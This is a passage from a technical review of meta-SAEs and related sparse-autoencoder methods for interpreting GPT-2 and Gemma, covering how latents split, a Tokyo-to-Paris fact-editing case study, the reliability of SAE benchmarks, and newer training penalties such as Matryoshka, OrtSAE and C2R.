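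Bussmann and colleagues also found that meta-latents are closer to being at right angles to each other than the latents they decompose. The angles between latents in the 3,072-latent SAE have a similar distribution, so the authors conclude that the difference comes from dictionary size. The difference therefore doesn't show that meta-latents are more basic.

A match between meta-latents and the latents of a small SAE is weaker evidence that both methods have found something real than it would be if the methods were independent. The small SAE and the primary SAE learned from activations at the same layer of the same model, under the same sparsity penalty. If that penalty had led both to merge two features, the meta-SAE could reproduce the merger and still match the small SAE perfectly.

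### Replacing the meta-latents

A stricter test is to use the small SAEs' directions in place of the meta-latents and see how well they do the same job. Bussmann and colleagues built three variants of the meta-SAE:

1. They replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar decoder direction from four ordinary SAEs, which had between 768 and 6,144 latents.
2. They made the same replacement and then trained the encoder for another 5,000 passes, so that it could adapt to the new directions.
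3. They used random directions as a control.

The second variant reconstructed the primary SAE's decoder directions only slightly worse than the original meta-SAE did. Leask and colleagues likewise report a small decrease and conclude that latents in larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones.

This result is more informative than the count of matches above 0.7. Suppose a replacement has similarity $c$ with the original meta-latent and is unrelated to everything else in the decoder direction. With the best possible activation, it explains $c^2$ times as much variance as the original did. If every replacement had a similarity of 0.7, the variance explained would fall from 55% to about 27%, much more than the slight decrease reported. At 0.9 it would be 45%, and at 0.95 about 50%. So either the meta-latents that explain most of the variance have very close matches, or the replacements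 compensate by capturing other parts of the decoder directions.

The test favored the smaller SAEs, however. The four SAEs have 11,520 latents in total, five times as many candidates as there were meta-latents. (A caption in the 2025 paper mentions only one SAE of similar size, which would be a harder test.) The researchers also used the trained meta-SAE to choose the replacements. They showed that small SAEs contain a good set of parts for the large SAE's latents, but not that someone could find this set without first training a meta-SAE.

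The random control is also less useful because the post doesn't say whether its encoder was retrained. An encoder trained to detect "German" would worsen the results if it added an arbitrary direction, so without retraining, almost any sensible set of directions would beat the control. A better control would be 2,304 latents drawn at random from the same four SAEs, with a retrained encoder. It would show whether the match with the meta-latents matters or whether any collection of broad latents would work as well.

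### Different connections between latents

Another comparison in the post supports the opposite conclusion. Bussmann and colleagues compared how the two dictionaries group the primary SAE's 49,152 latents, rather than comparing the dictionaries' directions. They built two graphs with these latents as points. They connected two latents in the first graph if the pair shared a meta-latent, and in the second if both had a cosine similarity above a threshold with the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. They set the threshold so that both graphs had the same number of connections.

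Only 28.92% of the connections were the same. The authors conclude that the meta-SAE "uncovers substantially different latent relationships" from those given by similarity to a small SAE.

The overlap is still far above chance. If all meta-latents were equally common, each latent would connect to at most about 340 others, or 0.7% of the dictionary, and two unrelated graphs would share about 0.7% of their connections. The actual chance overlap is somewhat higher because a few very common meta-latents create a large share of the connections.

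Comparing connections also makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because two latents stay connected only if both keep their link to the same part. As a rough model, suppose each link between a latent and a part has a probability $q$ of appearing under both methods, independently of the others. Then about $q^2$ of the connections appear under both methods. An overlap of 28.92% corresponds to a $q$ of about 54%, so the methods agree on slightly more than half of the parts.

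Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rule for drawing connections. The meta-SAE gives every latent about four parts, chosen to reconstruct it together, whereas a fixed similarity threshold gives some latents many links and others none. With a threshold of 0.34, the "sheet of" latent would have at least five links to latents in the small SAE, the strongest with a similarity of 0.62. The Einstein latent would have three links, and the "parted" latent would have none because its closest neighbour has a similarity of only 0.33. The meta-SAE finds five or six parts for each of these three latents.

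A list of nearest neighbours can also count the same component several times. The five neighbours published for "sheet of" must overlap heavily, because the squares of their similarities add up to about 1.2, and this sum could not exceed 1 if their directions were at right angles to each other. Three of the five are general patterns with "of". A sparse reconstruction is less likely to repeat a component in this way, because a second "of" direction adds little once the first is active.

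The 28.92% is compatible with the replacement test because a meta-SAE can learn nearly the same directions as a small SAE and still assign them to latents differently. Computing the same figure for two meta-SAEs trained with different random seeds would help show how much of the disagreement is not due to the seeds. If they shared only 40% of their connections, most of the difference from the small SAE would be noise.

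### Sparse regression as an alternative

A fairer way to use the small SAE would be to choose a few of its latents that together reconstruct each large latent. This is sparse linear regression. If $u_j$ are the decoder directions of the small SAE, one looks for coefficients $a_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\Big\|d_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j\Big\|^2$$

with only about four of them different from zero. The directions are fixed in advance, whereas a meta-SAE learns them.

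Bussmann and colleagues think smaller SAEs could plausibly give similar results to meta-SAEs, and say meta-SAEs may be unnecessary where smaller SAEs are available. In the post's comments, one author expected many of the results to look similar with sparse regression, but said they hadn't checked.

The advantages of a meta-SAE are then mostly practical. BatchTopK makes it easy to set the average number of parts. Training also takes less compute, especially for someone who wants decompositions at many levels of detail. The ordinary SAEs were each trained on 300 million activations, which GPT-2 had to compute. The meta-SAE in the post was trained on about 33 million vectors, or 98 million going by the paper's description of its training, and needed only the decoder of the primary SAE.

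### What counts as common

A commenter on the post gave a reason to expect the two kinds of dictionary to differ systematically. An ordinary SAE learns from tokens, so it weights each concept by how often it occurs in text, whereas a meta-SAE weights every latent equally.

Suppose the primary SAE has 20 latents for programming syntax, each active on one token in a thousand, and 20 for astronomy, each active on one in a hundred thousand. If their activations are similar in strength, errors on syntax contribute a hundred times as much to a small ordinary SAE's loss as errors on astronomy. That SAE would reduce its loss most by learning several syntax latents and perhaps a single one for astronomy. In a meta-SAE's loss, the two groups have equal weight. The commenter therefore predicted that meta-latents would be less detailed for common concepts and more detailed for rare ones, provided the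 primary SAE has enough latents for the rare ones.

The effect may be weaker in practice, because the primary SAE also learned from tokens. It probably has more latents for common concepts, so those concepts make up more of the meta-SAE's training data. The author who replied found the prediction plausible and suggested another difference. Training rewards a meta-SAE for learning features that split into many latents, since one meta-latent then helps to reconstruct all of them. But the meta-SAE may also learn a feature that doesn't split, if that feature fully explains a latent that would otherwise be hard to reconstruct.

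Astronomy doesn't fit the prediction very well. It is presumably a fairly rare subject in web text, but its meta-latent is broader than the small SAE's latent. But one example proves little, and the meta-SAE also has a quarter fewer units.

The commenter's remedy was to sample decoder directions in proportion to their average activation on text. This amounts to minimising a weighted error:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\|d_i-\hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

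Here $w_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$. Weighting by the average *squared* activation would be closer to an ordinary SAE's loss, because an error in a latent's direction contributes to the squared reconstruction error in proportion to its squared activation, $f_i^2$. Neither weighting accounts for errors that cancel or add up when several latents are active together.

The commenter didn't claim that one weighting is more fundamental. Weighting by use should reconstruct activations better, while equal weighting treats every latent as equally worth explaining. *MetaSAEs* still uses the unweighted decoder matrix as training data. Weights could also help adapt a meta-SAE to a specialised dataset such as computer code, which a different reader asked about. A meta-SAE isn't trained on text, but measuring $w_i$ on code would make it concentrate on the latents that matter there.

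### How "talk" splits

The comparisons so far concern one large dictionary. To follow latents as they split, Bussmann and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on all 195,840 decoder directions from the eight GPT-2 SAEs. They counted a latent as a successor of one in a smaller SAE if the two had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

Their example is a latent in the 24,576-latent SAE that is active on the word "talk". It has a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. The post says that in the 49,152-latent SAE it splits into seven latents, and lists six. All six keep the meta-latent for talking, and five add others:

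| Latent in the 49,152-latent SAE | Additional meta-latents |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
| "talk" as the first word of a sentence | verbs in the imperative |
| "talk" about the future, as in "let's talk about" | "let's" and "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | none |
| "talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | verbs used as adjectives; explicit language |
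| "talking" and "chatting" | conversation, discussion or interview |

Most of these additions make sense, apart from "explicit language". They resemble the colour-and-shape example, with a word in place of the colour and a grammatical use in place of the shape. A meta-latent for imperative verbs is presumably useful for many verbs besides "talk".

However, the way this meta-SAE was trained favours the pattern. A broad latent such as "talk" may appear in nearly the same form in several of the eight SAEs. The training data then contain several near-copies of its direction, which makes the meta-SAE more likely to learn a meta-latent for that direction. The broad latent will then have only that meta-latent, while its successors will have it and at least one other. Bussmann and colleagues suspect that this largely explains the pattern. They also found that latents in smaller SAEs have fewer meta-latents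 on average, which the same bias would produce.

The bias explains why "talk" has a single part better than it explains what the successors add, since repeated copies of "talk" would not produce a meta-latent for imperatives. One could test the bias's effect by training a meta-SAE on the 49,152-latent SAE alone and checking whether the successors still share a part for talking. According to the post's summary, a meta-SAE trained on the larger SAE often recovers the structure of a split, but the experiment the post describes used all eight SAEs.

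The "talk" latents also differ from the Einstein latent because they are variations on one main component, whereas Einstein has six fairly small parts. A similarity above 0.7 means that the original "talk" direction accounts for about half or more of each successor's squared length. No latent in the 3,072-latent SAE has a similarity above 0.39 with Einstein. As in the stitching graphs, a threshold of 0.7 leaves out latents made equally of three or more unrelated parts.

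### Lower-level, more general or coarser

Bussmann and colleagues compare the large SAE, the small SAE and the meta-SAE to levels of description in natural science, such as cells and organisms or atoms and molecules. The analogy is imperfect, because a cell is part of an organism, while "scientist" is a more general concept that applies to Einstein and to other people. Bussmann and colleagues accept that meta-latents may not be at a lower level than SAE latents, and note that Einstein is arguably more fine-grained than "man" and may be the better abstraction for some purposes. *MetaSAEs* likewise allows that Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

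Meta-latents could also be merely coarser, combining things the model keeps separate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes hedging, in which a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features into one latent to reduce its error. The small SAE's latent for "economics, math, or physics" looks like an example. A meta-SAE with 2,304 units is similarly constrained, so its resemblance to a small SAE could mean either that both have found basic parts or that both have merged the same features.

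Geometry alone can't show whether a meta-latent is a component shared by a group of latents or the group's average, because the same vector can be both, as with the families of dog breeds. For example, the same "scientist" vector can be described as a part of Einstein or as an average of Einstein, Edison and Newton.

Splitting is weak evidence about scale for a related reason. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies" because it models everything as a sparse sum of parts. A broad latent dividing into narrower ones is therefore little evidence of whether the network itself has a hierarchy. Dictionary size is also an imperfect measure of scale. Peng and colleagues found that the latent for words starting with "a" got worse as dictionaries grew and then recovered at the largest sizes, but this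 effect disappeared once they matched the SAEs' sparsity.

Bussmann and colleagues relate the problem to two theories of concepts from the philosophy of mind, taken from Laurence and Margolis. On the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as its parts, as "blue square" has "blue" and "square". On the inferential model, a concept is tied to others by the inferences a thinker is disposed to make. Someone who thinks of Einstein readily infers "physicist", and someone who thinks of relativity infers "Einstein", but none of these concepts has to contain another. Such links can be circular, so if latents were related this way, they would form a network with no bottom level.

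The authors lean toward the containment model when they call some latents more atomic than others, but they don't commit to either model. The two models suggest different results for removing the German component from Einstein's direction. If the language model relies on that component, it should lose the association with Germany and keep the rest. The association should survive if later layers can infer "German" from whatever else identifies Einstein.

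## Intervention and task tests

Even if a person or a language model can label what a group of latents has in common, GPT-2 may not use that common part when it predicts text. In an intervention, researchers test this directly by changing the part and checking whether the model's predictions change as the label implies.

SAEs with more interpretable latents are only somewhat more likely to be useful for changing a model's behaviour. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked SAEs by interpretability score and by steering success and found a Kendall's tau of about 0.30 between the rankings. Ignoring ties, two randomly chosen SAEs therefore come in the same order on both rankings about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and sometimes reversed when more latents were active.

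### The RAVEL task

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around a demanding kind of intervention, in which one fact about an entity has to change while the others stay the same. For example, a method might try to move Paris to Asia while its people go on speaking French. The test works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the value of the feature that supposedly stores the continent.
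2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but overwrite the feature with the recorded value. The model should now predict "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still predict "French".

The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to that of the other city. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same. The overall score is their average:

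$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it preserves everything, and an edit that turns Paris completely into Tokyo also scores about 0.5. Only scores well above 0.5 are therefore evidence of a selective edit. A perfect score may be impossible, because a model might not store two attributes separately.

### From Tokyo to Paris

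Bussmann and colleagues tried a simplified version of this task on GPT-2 Small, in what they call an informal case study. They looked at country, language, continent and currency, which is not one of RAVEL's city attributes. GPT-2 Small is poor at producing such facts, so they compared the log-probabilities of three candidate answers instead of reading the model's text.

The primary SAE has a latent for Tokyo and another for Paris. The researchers first swapped the whole latents, setting the Tokyo latent to zero and the Paris latent to its usual activation on text about Paris. All four attributes changed to those of Paris.

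The researchers then edited the Tokyo latent's direction using its meta-latents. Tokyo has four: city references (281), names starting with T (389), references to Japan (572) and suffixes of the form "-i*o" (756). Paris shares the first and has four others: "-us" substrings (1512), French city names and regions (1728), features of words in Romance languages, such as accents (1809), and capital cities (1927). The researchers removed meta-latents 281, 389 and 572, added 1809 at the strength it has in the Paris latent, and rescaled the result to length 1.

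This intervention changed the preferred answers for Tokyo's language and currency to French and the euro, but left those for its country and continent as Japan and Asia. Each cell below gives the log-probability of the Tokyo answer, then that of the Paris answer.

| Attribute | Answers | Unmodified | Whole latents swapped | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan / France | −11.15 / −16.93 | −19.30 / −9.99 | −12.29 / −13.27 |
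| Language | Japanese / French | −9.56 / −16.40 | −14.14 / −9.86 | −12.21 / −10.87 |
| Continent | Asia / Europe | −12.41 / −14.85 | −14.61 / −13.31 | −13.14 / −14.38 |
| Currency | Yen / Euro | −11.20 / −14.97 | −13.24 / −12.35 | −13.27 / −11.50 |

If language was the target, the meta-latent edit has a Cause score of 1 and an Isolation score of 2/3, for an overall score of 0.83. The whole-latent swap has an overall score of 0.5.

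### How selective was the edit?

The margins are narrow. A difference of 1 in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7, so "Japan" fell from 326 times as likely as "France" to 2.7 times as likely. The log-probability gap between the countries moved 4.8 towards France, almost as far as the gap between the currencies moved towards the euro (5.5). The country counts as preserved mainly because Japan started with a larger lead.

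All the candidates are also very unlikely. Even the unmodified model gives the correct answer, "Japan", a log probability of −11.15, which taken literally is a probability of about 1 in 70,000. The experiment therefore shows which of three answers GPT-2 rates most likely, but gives little evidence of what it would write.

The edit could still be selective in a weaker sense, relative to the whole-latent swap. The meta-latent edit moved country and continent 32% as far as that swap did, language 74% as far and currency 119% as far. If a weaker swap moved all four gaps in proportion, country would change at 38% of full strength, before language at 62%, continent at 65% and currency at 81%. On this rough estimate, no partial swap would change language and currency while keeping Japan as Tokyo's country, so the meta-latents made a new kind of edit possible. This is the experiment's best evidence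 that they are useful, though it comes from one pair of cities.

The researchers found the edit by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents. There are eight different meta-latents, each of which can be present or absent, so there are 256 possible combinations. Four kinds of change came out of the search:

| Removed | Added | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| none (apparently) | 1512, 1728, 1809, 1927 | currency |
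| 281, 389, 572 | 1809 | language, currency |
| 281, 389, 572 | 1512 | country, language, currency |
| 281, 389, 572 | 1728 | all four |

If the four attributes could be controlled independently, 16 outcomes would be possible, counting no change. The search found five, and each includes all the changes in the one before it. A single control that moved from Tokyo to Paris would produce the same pattern if currency were the easiest attribute to change and continent the hardest. No combination changed only the country or only the language. RAVEL's standard is to change one attribute and preserve the rest, and only the currency edit meets it completely.

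The labels plausibly explain why a meta-latent for French places moves Tokyo to France and why one for Romance languages changes its language to French. But adding the "-us" meta-latent also moves Tokyo to France. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is because few capitals have this ending, but they find this explanation unsatisfactory. "Paris" isn't spelled that way, although the post elsewhere describes the meta-latent as responding to an "-us" sound. Either the label leaves out much of what this direction represents, or the edit works in a way the label doesn't describe.

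The removals are also puzzling because GPT-2 still predicts Japan after they take out both "city references" and "references to Japan", leaving only the "-i*o" suffix from Tokyo's four parts. The country must also be stored outside these meta-latents, perhaps in other latents that are active on the same text.

Several controls are missing:

- Replacing the Tokyo latent with its unedited reconstruction would show how much of the change comes from the meta-SAE's error, which is large.
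- Ordinary latents had one attempt, against up to 256 for meta-latents. A fairer comparison would also search over ordinary latents for Japan, France or the French language, at several strengths.
- The whole-latent swap set the Paris latent at every token position. If the meta-latent edit did the same, it may have made French words more likely in general, without changing anything specific to Tokyo. Applying it to a sentence about another city would help to check this.

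Bussmann and colleagues tested only a few city pairs, using Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, and published figures for one pair. They did not measure whether the edits damaged GPT-2's performance on other text. The 2025 paper does not include the experiment.

Even a more thorough RAVEL test would not show that meta-latents are the model's own units. When Korznikov and colleagues used RAVEL to test fact editing, their partly random SAEs did as well as fully trained ones (0.73 and 0.72). SAEs with completely random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, only modestly better than doing nothing. The test trains a mask to choose which latents to edit, and a good choice from a large dictionary can make up for poor directions. The search over Tokyo's and Paris's meta-latents had far fewer options, but it also selected for success. Running the same search on random decompositions of the two cities' latents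 would show how often it succeeds by luck.

### RAVEL with ordinary GPT-2 latents

No later published experiment appears to have steered a model with meta-latents. *MetaSAEs* cites steering as a reason for wanting more atomic latents, but its tests measure how often latents are active together and how well a language model can describe them.

The closest larger test used ordinary latents. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used 40 cities whose country and continent the model could name when given five examples. They paired each city with all 40, including itself, for 1,600 interventions per attribute, and kept a fifth of these for the final test. They trained a mask to select which latents to edit in each of four public SAEs.

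For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the raw neurons and to directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses examples of successful edits to learn a rotation of the activation space that separates the two attributes. These were the scores at layer 5, out of 100, for changing the country and keeping the continent:

| Units edited | Disentangle score |
|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 |
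| Neurons | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 70 |
| Bloom's SAE | 64 |
| Two SAEs from Apollo Research | 44 each |

Editing neurons gave the right country 97% of the time but preserved the continent only 49% of the time. The best SAE had the same problem, and the Apollo SAEs scored lower than leaving the activation alone would. Reconstruction error is partly responsible. At layer 1, GPT-2 got almost none of these facts right when one SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation, even without any edit.

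The DAS score shows that GPT-2 has separate linear directions for country and continent, so the entanglement comes from the dictionaries. Decomposing latents might help, and repeating this test with meta-latents would be a much better trial than testing one pair of cities. An earlier layer would also be worth using. The meta-SAE's directions come from the residual stream just before layer 8, and Chaudhary and Geiger found that DAS got worse after layer 7, as information about the city moved to other tokens.

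### Does any dictionary size work best?

If larger SAEs combine concepts, a smaller SAE may work better for a task that needs a broad concept. Leask and colleagues used two kinds of test to look for this effect in their eight GPT-2 SAEs.

The first test was sparse probing, which measures whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of either one latent or 50, and measured its accuracy on eight datasets, for tasks such as telling positive from negative Amazon reviews or identifying the language of a text. Using one latent tests whether the SAE has a dedicated latent for the concept, while using 50 allows for a concept that is split across several latents. The relationship between SAE size and accuracy was complex and varied by dataset.

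The second was targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether concepts have separate latents. Researchers train a probe for each class in a dataset, such as each profession in a set of biographies. They then set the latents most relevant to one class to zero and see which probes get worse. The score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \text{mean accuracy lost on the targeted class} - \text{mean accuracy lost on the other classes}$$

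The paper's formula uses the accuracies themselves, which would reverse the sign, but this is probably a mistake. When up to 50 latents were removed, scores on two datasets generally fell as dictionaries grew, though not at every step.

A fixed limit of 50 latents puts larger SAEs at a disadvantage, so this trend does not necessarily show that they separate concepts less well. If "nurse" has 40 relevant latents in a small SAE and 200 in a large one, removing 50 can erase the concept from the first but not the second. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose *SAEBench* suite of SAE tests includes this one, point out that setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if one has found all of its latents. Steering does not require finding them all, because changing a few important latents can be enough to alter behaviour. The Tokyo edit could therefore work even if its meta-latents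 held only part of what GPT-2 represents about language.

A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), gives further reason to doubt the trend. It tested the SAEBench measures in three ways, first by running each one five times on the same Gemma 2 2B SAE and changing only the random seed. With 50 latents removed, targeted probe perturbation had an average score of 0.094, and two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083 for single runs to tell them apart reliably.

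The second test tracked the score during SAE training, when a sensible score should rise. Targeted probe perturbation fell during training in every SAE when 50 or more latents were removed. In the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features. With 10 latents removed, the score had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true features. It was higher (0.42) for features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. Chanin recommends against using the measure at all.

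Sparse probing did better. On the synthetic data, its scores correlated with how well the SAEs matched the true features, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.87 for features within the SAEs' capacity, depending on the task and the number of latents. A version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit. The standard version has only five, and two SAEs have to differ by 3.5 percentage points in average one-latent accuracy before the difference can be distinguished from noise. On a single dataset, the threshold would be roughly $\sqrt{5}$ times as large, or about 8 percentage points, if the noise is independent across datasets. Some of the variation that Leask and colleagues saw from one size to the next could be such noise. Their 50-latent probes may also fail to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, since 16 latents were already enough for over 99% accuracy on single synthetic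 features in almost every SAE, regardless of quality.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task, though they acknowledge that their methods can't predict which size that will be. After the audit, little of the support for this advice from targeted probe perturbation remains. The probing results still give no reason to prefer one size for every task, but they don't establish that each task has its own best size. The differences between sizes might be small enough that the top result is due to chance. Training several SAEs of each size with different seeds would settle this, because a real advantage should recur across seeds. Until then, the advice is a reasonable precaution, provided that researchers compare sizes on the task they care about and repeat the comparison before trusting a small difference.

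## Meta-SAEs as a measure and as a training penalty

If the sparsity penalty leads SAEs to combine features, a different training method might produce fewer combined latents. A meta-SAE can help test whether it does. If the meta-SAE can accurately rebuild each of a dictionary's decoder directions from a few meta-latents, the latents probably share components. A more atomic dictionary should therefore be harder to rebuild.

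### Scoring Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used this score to test a new design. A Matryoshka SAE is a single dictionary in which a small first group of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group containing the first must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, its loss is the sum of the errors at every size:

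$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. If a general latent in the first group switched off whenever a specific latent from a later group was active, the first group's reconstruction would get worse. This removes much of the reward for absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and five nested sizes, along with a standard BatchTopK SAE of each size with the same L0. They trained a meta-SAE on each dictionary, with a quarter as many meta-latents as the dictionary had latents and an average of four active per direction. At the largest size, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the BatchTopK directions and 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka directions. The explained variance rose with dictionary size for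 BatchTopK but stayed roughly level for Matryoshka. One would expect this if wider standard dictionaries contain more combinations.

The Matryoshka SAE also did better on other tests in the paper. In a toy model with a known tree of features, it recovered the true directions almost exactly, whereas a standard SAE mixed parent features with their children. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

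### What else moves the score

The 55% for BatchTopK is not directly comparable to the 55.47% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2 Small, because the BatchTopK meta-dictionary is larger relative to its primary dictionary. A meta-dictionary a quarter the size of the primary one can explain 25% of the variance by copying one direction in four, without finding any shared parts. By the same kind of estimate as for GPT-2, it would explain about 2% on the remaining random directions, for a total of around 27%, compared with about 10% for the meta-dictionary used on GPT-2.

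If unrelated directions score roughly 27%, the BatchTopK dictionary is 28 points above that baseline and the Matryoshka dictionary is 15 points above it. Matryoshka training would then have removed nearly half of the shared structure, although the raw score is only about a quarter lower. As with GPT-2, though, directions concentrated in fewer dimensions would score higher, so part of the gap may not be due to composition.

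The primary SAE's sparsity probably matters too. In another study of Gemma 2 2B, discussed below, a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70 scored about 40% with the same meta-SAE settings. The SAE that scored 55% had an L0 of 32, and greater sparsity favors combining features. The gap between these two BatchTopK results is larger than the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. Comparisons must match the L0, as Bussmann and colleagues did.

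A low score can also mean that a dictionary is bad. Random directions would be very hard to decompose, so they would look almost perfectly atomic. The score is therefore useful only alongside a check that the dictionary still describes the model's activations. The Matryoshka SAE does. With an L0 of 40, it explained 70% of the variance in those activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

### The cheaper composition score

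Training a meta-SAE for every dictionary takes some work, so several papers use a simpler measure. For each latent, they find the most similar other latent in the same dictionary, and then average these similarities:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The Matryoshka paper treats a high average similarity as a sign of composition, because latents that share a part have similar directions. Later papers often call this average the "composition" score, but *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) uses "composition rate" for the variance explained by a meta-SAE and reports the average similarity separately.

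OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with an added penalty on similar decoder directions. At each training step, it divides the latents at random into chunks of 8,192, finds each latent's highest similarity to another latent in its chunk, and penalises the average of the squares of these values. Comparing latents only within chunks keeps the computation low. A version that applies the penalty at every fifth step adds 4% to 11% to the training time.

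Korznikov and colleagues scored four kinds of SAE both ways. Each had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, and came from layer 20 of its model:

| SAE | Gemma 2 2B: average highest similarity | Gemma 2 2B: meta-SAE score | Llama 3 8B: average highest similarity | Llama 3 8B: meta-SAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.517 | 0.413 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.327 | 0.461 |
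| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.149 | 0.323 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.107 | 0.316 |

The two measures mostly agree, but on Llama they rank the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs in opposite orders. Two hypothetical dictionaries show how this can happen. If every latent had one exact duplicate and was unrelated to the rest, the average highest similarity would be 1, even though no latent was a combination of parts. A quarter-size meta-SAE could copy half of the distinct directions and would score only about 50%. If instead every latent was the sum of four equal parts, and no two latents shared more than one part, the average highest similarity would be at most 0.25, which is lower than the values for the BatchTopK SAEs in the table. But a meta-SAE that learned the parts could reconstruct every latent perfectly.

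The average similarity is most sensitive to near-duplicates and can miss latents made of many small parts. The Einstein latent has six small parts, so the meta-SAE score better measures what Leask and colleagues described.

OrtSAE's low average similarity is also weak evidence of atomic latents, because its training penalises almost exactly this quantity. The meta-SAE score is a more independent test. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE's score was 0.06, or 15%, lower than BatchTopK's. At layer 20 it was 0.15 lower, not far above the 0.27 estimated for unrelated directions. Inactive latents may account for a little of the difference, since they may keep nearly random directions. A later study found that 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were inactive, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's, which could lower OrtSAE's score by about 0.02.

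Absorption also fell by 65% at layer 12, although the penalty doesn't target it directly. Scores for interpretability and for editing facts about cities stayed about the same.

Korznikov and colleagues also rewrote some BatchTopK latents as sums of OrtSAE latents. A latent for the word "Queen" became an OrtSAE latent for "Queen" plus one for royal titles. A latent for "jaw" became one for "jaw", one for the mouth and one for the token "aw". These examples were selected from latents that OrtSAE could reconstruct with a similarity above 0.95. In both cases, the general component now has its own latent, but the sum still needs a latent for the original word. Similarly, Einstein's meta-latents left out a large part of the direction.

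### When low similarity stops being informative

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, penalise similar latents more heavily when they are strongly active. For each latent $i$ with nearest neighbour $j$, the penalty is

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|z_i\|_2 + \|z_j\|_2\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, with negative values set to zero, and $z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations across a batch. The idea is to make it expensive for two latents to divide the work of representing one feature. Over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, the average highest similarity was 0.333 for BatchTopK, 0.187 for Matryoshka, 0.104 for OrtSAE and 0.099 for C2R.

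The last two values are close to what chance would give. For 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a rough calculation puts the average highest similarity at about 0.09. C2R reached 0.078 at layer 20, and C2R combined with OrtSAE reached 0.066 at layer 12, so these dictionaries spread their directions more evenly than random ones. Such even spacing is an odd target if the model's own features are related, as the days of the week are. Below about 0.1, a further fall in similarity doesn't clearly indicate more atomic latents.

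Jin and colleagues also provide evidence that composition and absorption are separate problems, so measuring only one can mislead. In one variant, they penalised all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours. Absorption fell to 0.026, from 0.199 for BatchTopK, but the average highest similarity rose from 0.332 to 0.566, and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well.

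An SAE can have low similarity between its decoder directions without a penalty on them. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy into the SAE, so that a child latent can be active only when its parent is. On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAE's average highest similarity was slightly higher than that of Matryoshka SAEs, and both were far lower than a TopK SAE's. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAE's was lower than Matryoshka's.

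In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) test more practically whether latents are separate. They penalise the squared overlap between decoder directions, then swap one latent for another while the model solves a maths problem. In their example, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" turns Mike into Aquaman, and the model still gets the right answer, 624 pages. However, they first fine-tune Gemma 2 2B to work with the new dictionary. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to use nearly orthogonal latents, but is weaker evidence about which units it used before fine-tuning.

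### Training against a meta-SAE

Penalties on pairs of latents can miss a latent that shares a little with many others. A meta-SAE can detect such a latent, so it is a natural basis for a penalty. In a 2024 discussion of feature absorption, Bart Bussmann, lead author on the original meta-SAE post, proposed training an SAE and a meta-SAE as adversaries, with the SAE rewarded for directions that the meta-SAE can't easily decompose. The "lion" latent might then lose its "starts with L" component, and the general "starts with L" latent would be active on "lion" instead. Bussmann expected sparsity or reconstruction to worsen.

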